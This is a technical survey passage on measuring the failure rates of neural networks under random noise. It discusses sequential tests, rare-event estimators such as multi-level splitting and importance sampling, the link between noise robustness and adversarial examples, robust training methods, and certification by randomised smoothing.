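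**Weakened robustness.** Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, ask whether the share of failing perturbations within a radius is below a tolerated rate, here again θ. They prove that answering this exactly is PP-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as the well-known NP-complete problems, so they use sampling. The user sets a limit for each of the two errors, wrongly passing and wrongly failing a network. The procedure then has three steps:

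1. Calculate the number of trials N and the number of correct answers needed to pass.
2. Draw perturbations uniformly within the radius and count the correct answers.
3. Stop as soon as the count reaches the required number, or as soon as the remaining trials can no longer bring it there.

This kind of early stopping needs no correction for repeated looks, because it always gives the same verdict as the full N trials. It saves the most trials on networks that fail often. If the test allows seven failures, a network that fails on 10% of perturbations is rejected after about 80 trials, while a good network must complete nearly all N.

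However, the procedure does not meet its stated error limits. Its formulas use p(1 − p) as the standard deviation of a single trial instead of √(p(1 − p)). At p = 1%, that makes the spread ten times too small. With θ = 1% and both error limits at 0.1%, the formulas give 891 trials and allow seven failures. A network with p = 1% then passes about 33% of the time, not 0.1%. Meeting both limits takes roughly 11,000 trials if the second limit is applied to networks with p = 0.5%.

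The mistake affects borderline cases most, so the broad patterns in the experiments should still hold. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, ERAN could usually prove robustness only for radii below 2 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. With a tolerated failure rate of 0.1%, the sampling procedure passed 70% of images at a radius of 18.49.

Huang and colleagues also trained variants of one digit classifier, all 98.4% to 99.1% accurate on clean images, and searched for the largest noise radius at which each stayed below a 2% failure rate. The average radius, in the Euclidean norm, was 2,748 for the baseline, 1,734 for an overtrained version and 1,068 for one whose inputs had not been normalised. The noise test therefore revealed differences in quality that barely showed in the accuracy figures.

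*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PROVERO's series of tests with a single one. The test was designed to check whether compilers change a network's answers when they translate it into faster code, but it works for any failure that a computer can detect. After each trial, it computes a lower and an upper bound on p. It returns "yes" if the upper bound is at most θ, "no" if the lower bound is above θ + η, and "none" if neither has happened by a fixed maximum number of trials. A "yes" now means that p is at most θ itself. Each kind of wrong answer has a probability of at most α.

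The bounds must remain valid no matter how many times the test checks them. One version uses Clopper-Pearson bounds and divides α by the number of checks. With θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and α = 1%, this test runs for at most 22,105 trials. It returns "yes" after 1,523 trials if there are no failures, whereas a test with a single check would need only 459.

The other version uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain p at once with probability 1 − α. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) builds a simple one by allowing the n-th interval an error probability of 6α/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to α over infinitely many trials, so the tester may stop at any time. At 95% confidence and 1,000 trials, the interval is about 2.2 times as wide as Hoeffding's for a single look. Li and colleagues use a more refined sequence.

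In searches for the largest radius that gets a "yes", on four networks with 50 images each, the confidence-sequence version of ProCerDCL needed 83,000 to 130,000 trials per search and PROVERO needed 349,000 to 509,000. ProCerDCL's advantage shrank to a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 when it was forced to give an answer under PROVERO's looser guarantee. In 10,000 simulated tests with known failure rates outside the range from θ to θ + η, none gave a wrong answer.

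Most of the trials still needed are for cases where p is close to the threshold, and 61% of the trials went into tests that ended in "none". Sequential testing is therefore most useful when p is far from the threshold.

### What the bounds assume

All of these calculations require independent trials. Adding fresh random noise to one image for each trial meets this requirement, but testing related inputs may not. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related inputs and ρ is the correlation within a group. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten paraphrases with a correlation of 0.1, they give about as much information as 274 independent prompts. Running many trials on the same few images causes a similar problem when the claim is about a whole domain.

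The model and the software that runs it also have to stay fixed. When Li and colleagues processed images one at a time instead of in batches of 256, one network's answers changed in 4 of 25,088 cases. That is negligible for a failure-rate limit of 1% but not for a limit of 0.01%. A developer who repairs the model after seeing its failures has to restart the count of trials.

The perturbation distribution must also match the inputs that arise in use. Ray and Thakkar point out that their figure of three billion trials assumes exact knowledge of this distribution. If the tester has estimated it from data, the result has an additional uncertainty that more trials from the estimated distribution cannot remove.

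Testing many inputs creates more chances for error. If a tester examines 100 images at 95% confidence each, and the model's failure rate is exactly at the limit on all of them, about five will pass by luck. The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error probability by the number of images, so each image gets 0.05% instead of 5%. Showing that p is below 1% then takes 757 clean trials per image instead of 299, a moderate increase.

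A search over radii needs the same correction, because each radius tried is a separate test. Li and colleagues ran up to 32 tests per search, each with 99% confidence, but the guaranteed confidence for a whole search was only 68% to 78%. Raising it to 99% took about 1.5 times as many trials.

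## How can failures too rare for plain sampling be estimated?

Plain sampling records only whether the model failed on each trial. When failures are very rare, nearly every trial has the same result and adds little information. The margin is more informative, because a correct answer with a margin of 0.1 is much closer to a failure than one with a margin of 5. Rare-event methods use such near misses to guide sampling towards failures or to extrapolate from common results to rare ones.

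### Multi-level splitting

Multi-level splitting breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Kahn and Harris used it in 1951 to estimate the transmission of particles, and structural engineers use a closely related method called subset simulation. Webb and colleagues adapted multi-level splitting to neural networks.

The method needs a property function s(x) that rises as the model gets closer to failing and reaches zero when it fails. The margin with its sign reversed meets this requirement. The method climbs towards zero through a series of rising levels, L(1) < L(2) < … < L(K) = 0. The failure rate is then a product:

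p = P(1) · P(2) · … · P(K)

Here P(k) is the probability that s reaches level k, given that it has reached level k − 1. The sampler chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N perturbations from the perturbation distribution, run the model on each and compute s.
2. Find the value of s that the worst 10% of the samples reach, and make it the next level. If it is above zero, use zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of samples at or above the level. The share is 10% at every level except the last.
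4. If the level is zero, stop. The running product is the estimated failure rate.
5. Otherwise, discard the samples below the level and copy the survivors at random until there are N samples again.
6. Change each copy through M small random moves, so that the copies spread out. Then go back to step 2.

The moves in step 6 follow the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Each move proposes a small random change to the perturbation. With uniform noise, the sampler accepts the change if the new perturbation is within the radius and s is still at or above the current level. Otherwise it keeps the current perturbation. With other kinds of noise, the sampler also rejects some proposals that are less probable than the current perturbation. After enough moves, the samples resemble fresh draws from the part of the perturbation distribution at or above the level. Every move requires one run of the model, so this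 step accounts for nearly all of the computation.

If the model never fails, the levels approach zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a preset minimum, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment, and report a failure rate of zero. The sampler may have missed failures in that case, but a result above zero always comes with at least one failing input.

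### A worked example

Suppose a tester applies the method to a photograph of a road sign, with 1,000 samples and 250 moves per level. The worst 100 samples have s ≥ −1.3, so −1.3 is the first level. The next five levels are −1.0, −0.7, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, and each keeps 10% of the samples. After the last round of moves, 400 of the 1,000 samples have s ≥ 0. The estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4 = 0.0000004, or four in ten million.

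The six rounds of moves take 6 × 1,000 × 250 = 1.5 million runs of the model. If all the samples at each level were independent, the relative error of the estimate would be about

√( the sum of (1 − P(k)) / (N · P(k)) over all levels )

Each of the first six levels contributes 0.9/100 = 0.009 to the sum, and the last contributes 0.6/400 = 0.0015. The total is 0.0555, and its square root is 24%. Plain sampling needs about 45 million runs for the same precision. The table gives the results for other failure rates, with the same settings and 40% of the samples at the last level.

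| Failure rate | Runs with splitting | Ideal relative error | Runs with plain sampling for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 1,000 | 0.5 million | 14% | 13,000 |
| 4 in 100,000 | 1 million | 19% | 670,000 |
| 4 in 10 million | 1.5 million | 24% | 45 million |
| 4 in a billion | 2 million | 27% | 3.4 billion |

Splitting is more efficient than plain sampling only when the failure rate is below a few in 100,000. Its advantage then grows quickly as failures become rarer, because a failure rate 100 times lower adds only two levels.

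The real error is larger than the ideal one. After step 5, the 1,000 samples are copies of only 100, and 250 moves may not be enough to make them independent. More moves reduce the correlation but require more runs.

### Comparison with formal verification

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a network small enough for formal verification, which predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had found that 172 of 500 properties could fail and 328 could not. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per level, splitting found a failure for all 172 and reported a failure probability of zero for all 328. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest failures, even with ten billion trials per property. Plain sampling took about three minutes per run, while splitting took about three seconds.

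In this experiment, raising the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference, but keeping 25% or 50% of the samples at each level biased the estimates for the rarer failures. Webb and colleagues therefore settled on keeping 10%.

Larger inputs need more moves. On a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. A similar network for CIFAR-10 photographs, with about four times as many inputs, needed up to 2,000. On the largest network in the study, which had about two million parameters and sorted photographs into 100 classes, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate with only 300 samples. Its estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

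The method can also show side effects of training. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier while training it to resist perturbations of up to 0.1 in the maximum norm. Its failure rate at a radius of 0.2 fell, but at 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. They could not have seen this from the training method's certificates, because calculating them at these radii took more memory than the graphics card had.

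### The last-particle test

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned splitting into a pass-or-fail test with a known error probability. At each step, their method removes only the sample, or "particle", with the lowest s, replaces it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor and changes the copy through t random moves.

If the moves produce independent particles, the number of steps before the method reaches a failure follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of N · ln(1/p). A tester can therefore calculate in advance a number of steps that a model at the permitted limit would complete without failing only with a small probability α. The model being tested passes if it completes that many steps without failing.

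With two particles, a limit of 10⁻³⁰ and α = 1%, a model exactly at the limit would fail after about 138 steps on average, and the pass mark is 167. At 40 moves per step, the test takes at most 6,680 runs of the model. Webb and colleagues' method would need 30 levels to reach 10⁻³⁰, or 30 million runs with 1,000 samples and 1,000 moves.

The test is very strict with only two particles. A model with a failure rate of 10⁻³³, a thousand times below the limit, passes only about 12% of the time. With 20 particles, it passes about 90% of the time, but passing then requires 1,470 steps.

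Tit and colleagues compared their test with the verifier ERAN on 45 small networks for steering drones away from collisions, checking five properties of each. ERAN found 112 cases in which the property could fail. The last-particle test, with a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰, wrongly passed nine of them, with the same verdicts in all ten repetitions. Tit and colleagues suggest that the failures in these nine cases are even rarer than 10⁻⁵⁰. That is hard to believe for networks with only five inputs, because a cube-shaped failure region with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would span a ten-billionth of each input's range, which is too fine for the number format that networks normally use. It is at least as likely that the particles got stuck away from the failures.

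The test is much more useful for networks that verifiers can't handle. On ImageNet photographs with uniform noise of radius 0.02, testing ResNet-50 took about 34 seconds and 1,537 runs per image, and 81% of the images passed at a limit of 10⁻¹⁵.

The test's weak point is its assumption that the particles are independent, which is strictly true only after infinitely many moves. With two particles, for example, the replacement is always a copy of the only survivor, so after the first step the entire run descends from a single random starting point.

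### Using gradients

Random moves are inefficient on large images because few of the possible directions lead towards a failure. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, instead steer the moves using the gradient of s, the rate at which s changes with each input number. This gradient takes little computation for a neural network.

Gradient-based moves need a smooth target, so the method replaces the hard levels with weights. Let V(x) be the distance from failure, which is −s(x) for a correct answer and zero for a failure. Each sample has the weight exp(−β · V(x)). At β = 0 all samples count equally, and as β rises the weight shifts to the failures. When β increases by Δ, the method multiplies the running estimate by the average of exp(−Δ · V(x)). With Δ = 2, a sample at a distance of 0.5 contributes e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and a failing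 sample contributes 1. The method then replaces some of the low-weight samples with copies of others and moves all the samples using the gradient. An acceptance rule like Metropolis-Hastings ensures that these moves preserve the weighted distribution.

Tit and colleagues count each gradient as two runs of the model. On a simple linear model with a known failure rate of 10⁻⁶, gradients helped only when the number of runs was small. At a failure rate of 10⁻¹², they clearly helped at every number of runs tested. On a digit classifier with uniform noise of radius 0.15, ten gradient-based moves per step were enough to reach the reference value. Webb and colleagues' method needed at least 500 moves, and its estimates were far too low with fewer.

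The difference was even larger on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18 network with noise of radius 0.01, Webb and colleagues' method returned a failure rate of zero at every setting, while the gradient-based versions found failures and gave similar estimates. A reported failure rate of zero can therefore mean that the sampler made too few moves.

These comparisons have limits. The ImageNet experiments used only one image for each of two networks. The digit classifier had no independent true value, so Tit and colleagues took their reference from a long run of their own method. Any failures the method misses would also be missing from the reference. The method also requires access to the network's internals, which a tester of a commercial system may not have.

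### Importance sampling around the most probable failure

Importance sampling draws the perturbations from a different distribution in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Let f be the density of the real noise and q the density of the substitute. Each failing sample counts as f(x)/q(x) failures, so the estimate from n samples is

p̂ = (1/n) · the sum of f(x)/q(x) over the failing samples

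For Gaussian noise, a common choice is to keep the shape of the noise and move its centre to the most probable failure point, which engineers call the design point. If the noise is equally strong in every pixel, the design point is the failing input closest to the original image in Euclidean distance.

Shifting the noise towards failures can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a model fails whenever the noise exceeds five standard deviations in one particular direction. The failure rate is about 2.9 in ten million, and plain sampling needs roughly 350 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. If the tester centres the noise on the most probable failure point, half of the samples fail, and about 570 runs are enough.

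Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it tends to scale poorly with the number of inputs. The number of inputs makes no difference in the example above, because the two distributions differ in only one direction. The landslide study *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) used noise centred near the design point in 200 dimensions. With 300 model runs, it estimated a failure rate of 9.1 in 10,000 (interval 6.5 to 12).

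The difficulty is finding the right point. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to search for it. Tit and Furon's method gave accurate estimates for networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the attack and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

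If the attack misses a failure region, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the model above also fails when the noise exceeds 4.8 standard deviations in the opposite direction, and the attack finds only the first region. The true failure rate is now almost four times as high, but practically no samples will land in the second region. The estimate therefore stays at 2.9 in ten million, and the error calculated from the samples is still 10%. He, Ding and colleagues (2020) warn of such undetected underestimation in learning-based systems. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by using exact optimisation to find all the locally most probable failure points, but this becomes very slow for large networks.

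### RoMA

In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) extrapolate from 1,000 ordinary noisy copies of an image instead of searching for failures. They run the network on each copy and record its highest confidence in any wrong label, on a scale from 0 to 1. They count a wrong label as a failure only if its confidence is above 0.6, because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is lower.

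If these scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine the failure rate. For one image, the mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059. The limit of 0.6 is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 4%.

Most images are less convenient. The scores passed a test of normality, the Anderson-Darling test, for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the others, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with

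(x^λ − 1) / λ

and uses standard software to choose the λ that brings the scores closest to a normal distribution. It transforms the limit in the same way. For one such image, the limit was 3.7 standard deviations above the mean after the transformation, or about one failure in 10,000 trials. If the transformed scores still fail the normality test, RoMA gives no answer. It gave an answer in 82% of cases in an experiment with many noise radii, and in 90% of cases at a radius of 0.04. The second experiment covered all 10,000 images in 37 minutes.

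If the scores were exactly normal, a thousand trials would be enough to estimate a failure rate of three in ten million with a relative error of about 60%. But the normality test can't check the far tail of the distribution, where such rare failures lie. If a separate group of failures has a probability of one in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 will contain none of them 99% of the time. Levy and Katz write that the test "guarantees the soundness" of their scores, but this claim is too strong, because passing the test means only that 1,000 samples showed no clear departure from normality.

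Such extrapolation can be far off even for a failure rate of about one in 1,000. In the landslide study, a lognormal curve fitted to ordinary random samples gave a failure rate 2.7 times as high as importance sampling did. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* concludes that an accurate estimate of the tail needs data from the failure region itself. The fitted curve overestimated the failure rate in this case, but in another it could underestimate it. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* applies both importance sampling and extrapolation to rare outputs of language models.

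### Missed failure regions

The greatest danger with rare-event methods is that they miss an isolated group of failures and make the model look safe. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, explain how this happens in methods that move toward failure one level at a time. One of their examples has two inputs, a and b, each with standard normal noise. The system fails if a is at least 4, which has a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, or if b is at least 5, which is about 110 times less probable.

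A sampler can miss the more probable failures because of the shape of the property function. Along b, the function rises steeply up to b = 2 and slowly after that. Along a, it rises slowly up to a = 3.5 and steeply after that. At the level where b = 2, only about one surviving sample in 200 is on the way to the more probable failures, so a sampler that keeps 100 survivors can easily lose every sample leading there. The remaining samples then move toward b = 5, and the estimated failure rate is 110 times too low. In 100 runs of a similar method, the estimates formed two separate clusters, depending on whether the run had found the main failure region.

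Repeated runs can therefore expose the problem if some of them find the missing region. If each run has a one-in-five chance of finding it, ten runs will all miss it 11% of the time. In the drone experiment, agreement between ten runs did not prevent nine wrong passes.

The mean is the right way to combine runs of an unbiased method, though it is very uncertain when it depends on one or two runs. An unbiased method is right on average, so if most runs are far too low, a few must be far too high. In the example with a and b, if four runs in five find only the small region, the fifth run's estimate must be about five times the true failure rate. A tester who takes the median, or discards the high result as an outlier, ignores the only run that found the main failure region.

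Gradients reduce the number of moves a sample needs to reach a failure, but they don't necessarily lead to the most probable ones. Kinnear and DiazDelaO give a second example in which almost every path that follows the gradient from a random starting point ends away from the most probable failures. Their method restarts the search many times and keeps each new search out of regions already explored. If the point halfway between two points is further from failure than both, the method treats them as belonging to separate regions. It then samples around all the failure regions it has found. Kinnear and DiazDelaO tested it on engineering problems and numerical examples, so its value for large neural networks is still unknown. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines rising levels with importance sampling for the same purpose.

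Replacing the hand-made property function with a learned one may also help. In *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a neural network turns each input into a list of features, and a score measures how close these are to the features of known failures. On handwritten digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a tuned version of ordinary subset simulation, which consistently overestimated the failure rate. However, the method needs labelled failures to begin with, so it may overlook failures that look different from these.

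SCARCE also guarantees, at 95% confidence, that its estimate is at most 20 times the probability it is meant to estimate, even if the tester stops at an early level. This limits overestimation, but a safety test mainly needs a limit on underestimation. A method by He and colleagues aims to provide one through a conservative upper bound on the failure rate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a study of self-driving cars, objects that the leading method with a correctness guarantee can compute only an upper bound, and only under certain conditions. Its own method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling but has no such guarantee, so a low estimate may still mean that the sampler missed some failures.

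## What does a noise test say about the worst case?

Even the exact failure rate under noise is not enough to determine the smallest change an attacker would need, because that also depends on the shape of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model switches from one label to another. If the boundary is flat, each quantity determines the other.

### A flat boundary

Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and lies at a Euclidean distance r. An attacker then needs a perturbation of length r, pointing straight at the boundary. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and this part is a normal variable with standard deviation s, however many pixels there are. The model fails when it exceeds r, so the failure rate is

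p = Φ(−r/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With r = 1 and s = 0.25, the failure rate is Φ(−4), or about 3 in 100,000. The noise vector's length is almost always close to s√3,072, which is 13.9. The model therefore withstands nearly all random perturbations of length about 14, but an attacker can defeat it with one of length 1.

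A tester who has measured p can also use the formula to find the distance to the boundary, r = −s · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

| Failure rate under noise | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 s |
| 1% | 2.33 s |
| 0.1% | 3.09 s |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 s |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 s |

A model that fails on one noisy input in a billion fails ten million times less often than a model that fails on 1% of them, but its boundary is only 2.6 times as far away. So even the tiny failure rates that rare-event methods can estimate are weak evidence of security.

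Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how the gap depends on the number of input values, d. They pick a random direction and calculate how far one must go along it, forwards or backwards, before the label changes. For a flat boundary, this distance is on the order of √d times r, or about 55 times r for 3,072 values. They also consider an attacker who can choose any perturbation within m randomly selected dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation of about √(d/m) times r. With control over 1% of the dimensions, that is about ten times r, which may still be invisible.

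Real boundaries are curved, and Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar result for them, provided the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. For random directions and 3,072 values, their theorem requires this radius to be at least 15,000 times r, so the boundary must be almost flat. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and they report that their estimates closely matched the behaviour of several deep networks.

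### Do errors in noise imply adversarial examples?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the flat-boundary formula on networks that classify CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, that error would lie 2.33 times the noise level away from the clean image, and for most images the attack found an error close to that distance. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are unsurprising, because networks that fail this often in noise should have errors about as close to the clean image as the ones attackers find.

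The formula can still be far off for a single image. At a noise level of 0.08, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From this, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.25, and a search for that label found one at 0.19. But a search for any wrong label found an "indri" error at 0.024, about an eighth of that distance.

Ford and colleagues' second argument uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and needs no assumption about the model. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to an image, and a model fails on a share p of the noisy copies, with p below one half. Then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within a distance of −s · Φ⁻¹(p) from a failure. For an image with 3,072 values, p = 1% and s = 0.1, this distance is 0.23, while the noisy copies are about 5.5 away from the clean image. Most noisy copies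 that the model classifies correctly are therefore very close to an error.

The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. In principle, a model could be right everywhere within a distance of 5 from the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. It would fail on practically every noisy copy in this example, although the clean image would be unusually safe from attack. A clean image can also be easy to attack when the failure rate is low, because a tiny failure region right next to it hardly affects that rate. For clean images, inferring vulnerability to attack from noise tests depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which has been observed in particular networks but isn't guaranteed.

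If robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial examples are linked, improving one should improve the other. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images and training on adversarial examples each improved both. But adversarial training had made a well-known network for handwritten digits more resistant to small attacks without making it more accurate in noise. Adversarial training also did not help with every natural disturbance. Under the strongest change of contrast, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.7% to 55.3%.

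### Training for noise or for attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its average loss, a measure of error, on the training images. The two robust versions change the images:

- Noise training minimises the average loss on x + δ, with δ drawn from the perturbation distribution.
- Adversarial training minimises the average of the largest loss within the radius, which it approximates by attacking the network throughout training.

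In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) argue for noise training. It takes no more computation than ordinary training, because one random perturbation per image is usually enough. A single draw gives little information about one image, but the sampling errors cancel over a large training set. They also argue that worst-case robustness can be the wrong goal. For example, a network for medical scans might withstand every perturbation on 80% of the scans but often fail in random noise on the rest. A hospital with noisy scanners would do better with a network that is right on 95% of noisy scans overall, even if an attacker could fool it more often.

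Zhang and colleagues compare 13 training methods in PRBench. The table shows four of them for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. AT-PR is a hybrid method that runs several attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of inputs that the network misclassifies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Uniform noise, radius 0.03 | Uniform noise, radius 0.12 | AutoAttack | Seconds per pass through the data |
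|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 44.01% | 160 |

Adversarial training outperformed noise training even on noisy inputs, both here and in most of the benchmark's comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues describe probabilistic robustness as coming "for free" with it. They cautiously propose a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at noise. They also note that adversarial training gives lower accuracy on clean images and a larger gap between training and test performance.

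The noise scores leave out images that a network misclassifies without noise. This makes the adversarially trained network, which misclassifies 16% of clean images, look more accurate than it is. Multiplying a network's noise score by its clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on noisy copies of all the test images. At radius 0.03, this estimate is 93% for the standard network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At radius 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better, with 80% against 45%.

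A network trained with Gaussian noise compares better with adversarial training. It was 93.32% accurate on clean images and kept 96.22% of its correct answers under uniform noise of radius 0.08 and 85.32% at radius 0.12. By the same calculation, it is right on 90% of all noisy images at radius 0.08, compared with 82% for adversarial training, and both are right on 80% at radius 0.12. Contrary to the hypothesis, Gaussian noise training, which takes less computation, seems to be the better choice for a user who faces only pixel noise up to this strength.

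The benchmark's noise scores are also averages. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per image, which is enough to compare methods over thousands of images. But for a single image, 100 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, so the benchmark can't show that any particular image is safe.

PRBench predates *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT), which Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir introduced in September 2026. PAT creates adversarial examples by alternating random noise with gradient steps that raise the loss, while a penalty on distance keeps the image close to the original. It then weights each example by exp(−β · loss), so that those with the highest loss count slightly less.

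Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir derive the method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They write it in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but the terms cancel to leave a simple rule, known as Markov's inequality:

failure rate ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss at any failure)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. When the network fails, this probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. If the average loss under noise is 0.07, the network therefore fails at most about 10% of the time.

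Noise training minimises the average loss under noise. In practice, PAT is much closer to adversarial training, because it gives examples almost equal weight. With the suggested β = 0.001, even a loss of 10 reduces an example's weight by only 1%.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, PAT kept 80.62% of the answers correct at a noise scale of 0.2, compared with 77.03% for standard adversarial training. At a scale of 0.1, the two were almost equal (95.53% and 95.26%). Under a standard attack, PAT's accuracy was 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for standard adversarial training. PAT therefore gains less than four points under noise but loses about 13 under attack, which shows that the two goals can conflict even within adversarial training. The comparison omits plain noise training, the most natural alternative.

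### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses a noise test to prove robustness against attackers, but it has to change the classifier to do so. It turns any base classifier, such as an ordinary neural network, into a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and answers with the most common label. Earlier researchers had proposed the idea and proved weaker guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee.

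Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and q the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If q is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

This is the flat-boundary formula again, with 1 − q as the failure rate. Here it is a guarantee, and it holds for boundaries of any shape. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier, among all those with the same q, would lose the most votes as a result. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, whose winning share falls to

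Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. For example, R is 1.16 when q = 99% and σ = 0.5. An attacker who moves the image half that far cannot reduce the winning label's share below 88%, so that label stays in the majority.

Nobody can compute q exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
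2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for this label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the label's true share, with an error probability of 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it as q in the formula and report the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because, if the label won the first vote by luck, reusing the same copies would inflate the estimate of q. If the label gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is 98.9% and the certified radius is 2.29σ. If q were known to be exactly 99%, the radius would be 2.33σ, so the uncertainty reduces the radius only slightly in this case.

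It costs much more when the vote is unanimous. With n votes for the same label and none for any other, the lower bound on q is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, which certifies a radius of only 3.81σ. The base classifier might give this label to every possible image, in which case the true radius would be infinite, but the votes can't establish that. Extra votes help very slowly:

| Unanimous votes | Certified radius |
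|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a larger radius in practice requires stronger noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base networks on noisy images, but accuracy still fell. Their best results on ImageNet are below, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

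| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

An ordinary ResNet-50, the same type of network, is right on about 76% of clean images.

These radii are small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by one step on the 0 to 255 scale produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.52, which the certificates for a radius of 1.0 don't cover. Changing each value by eight steps produces a length of 12.2. According to the title of a 2020 paper cited in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), smoothing might be unable to certify robustness in the maximum norm for high-dimensional images.

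Smoothing also takes time. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Labelling a photograph without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 votes it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force the classifier to abstain by moving an image to a point within the certified radius where the vote is almost tied.

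The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which decides by vote. If a manufacturer certifies it but installs the base network alone to save time, the guarantee no longer applies.

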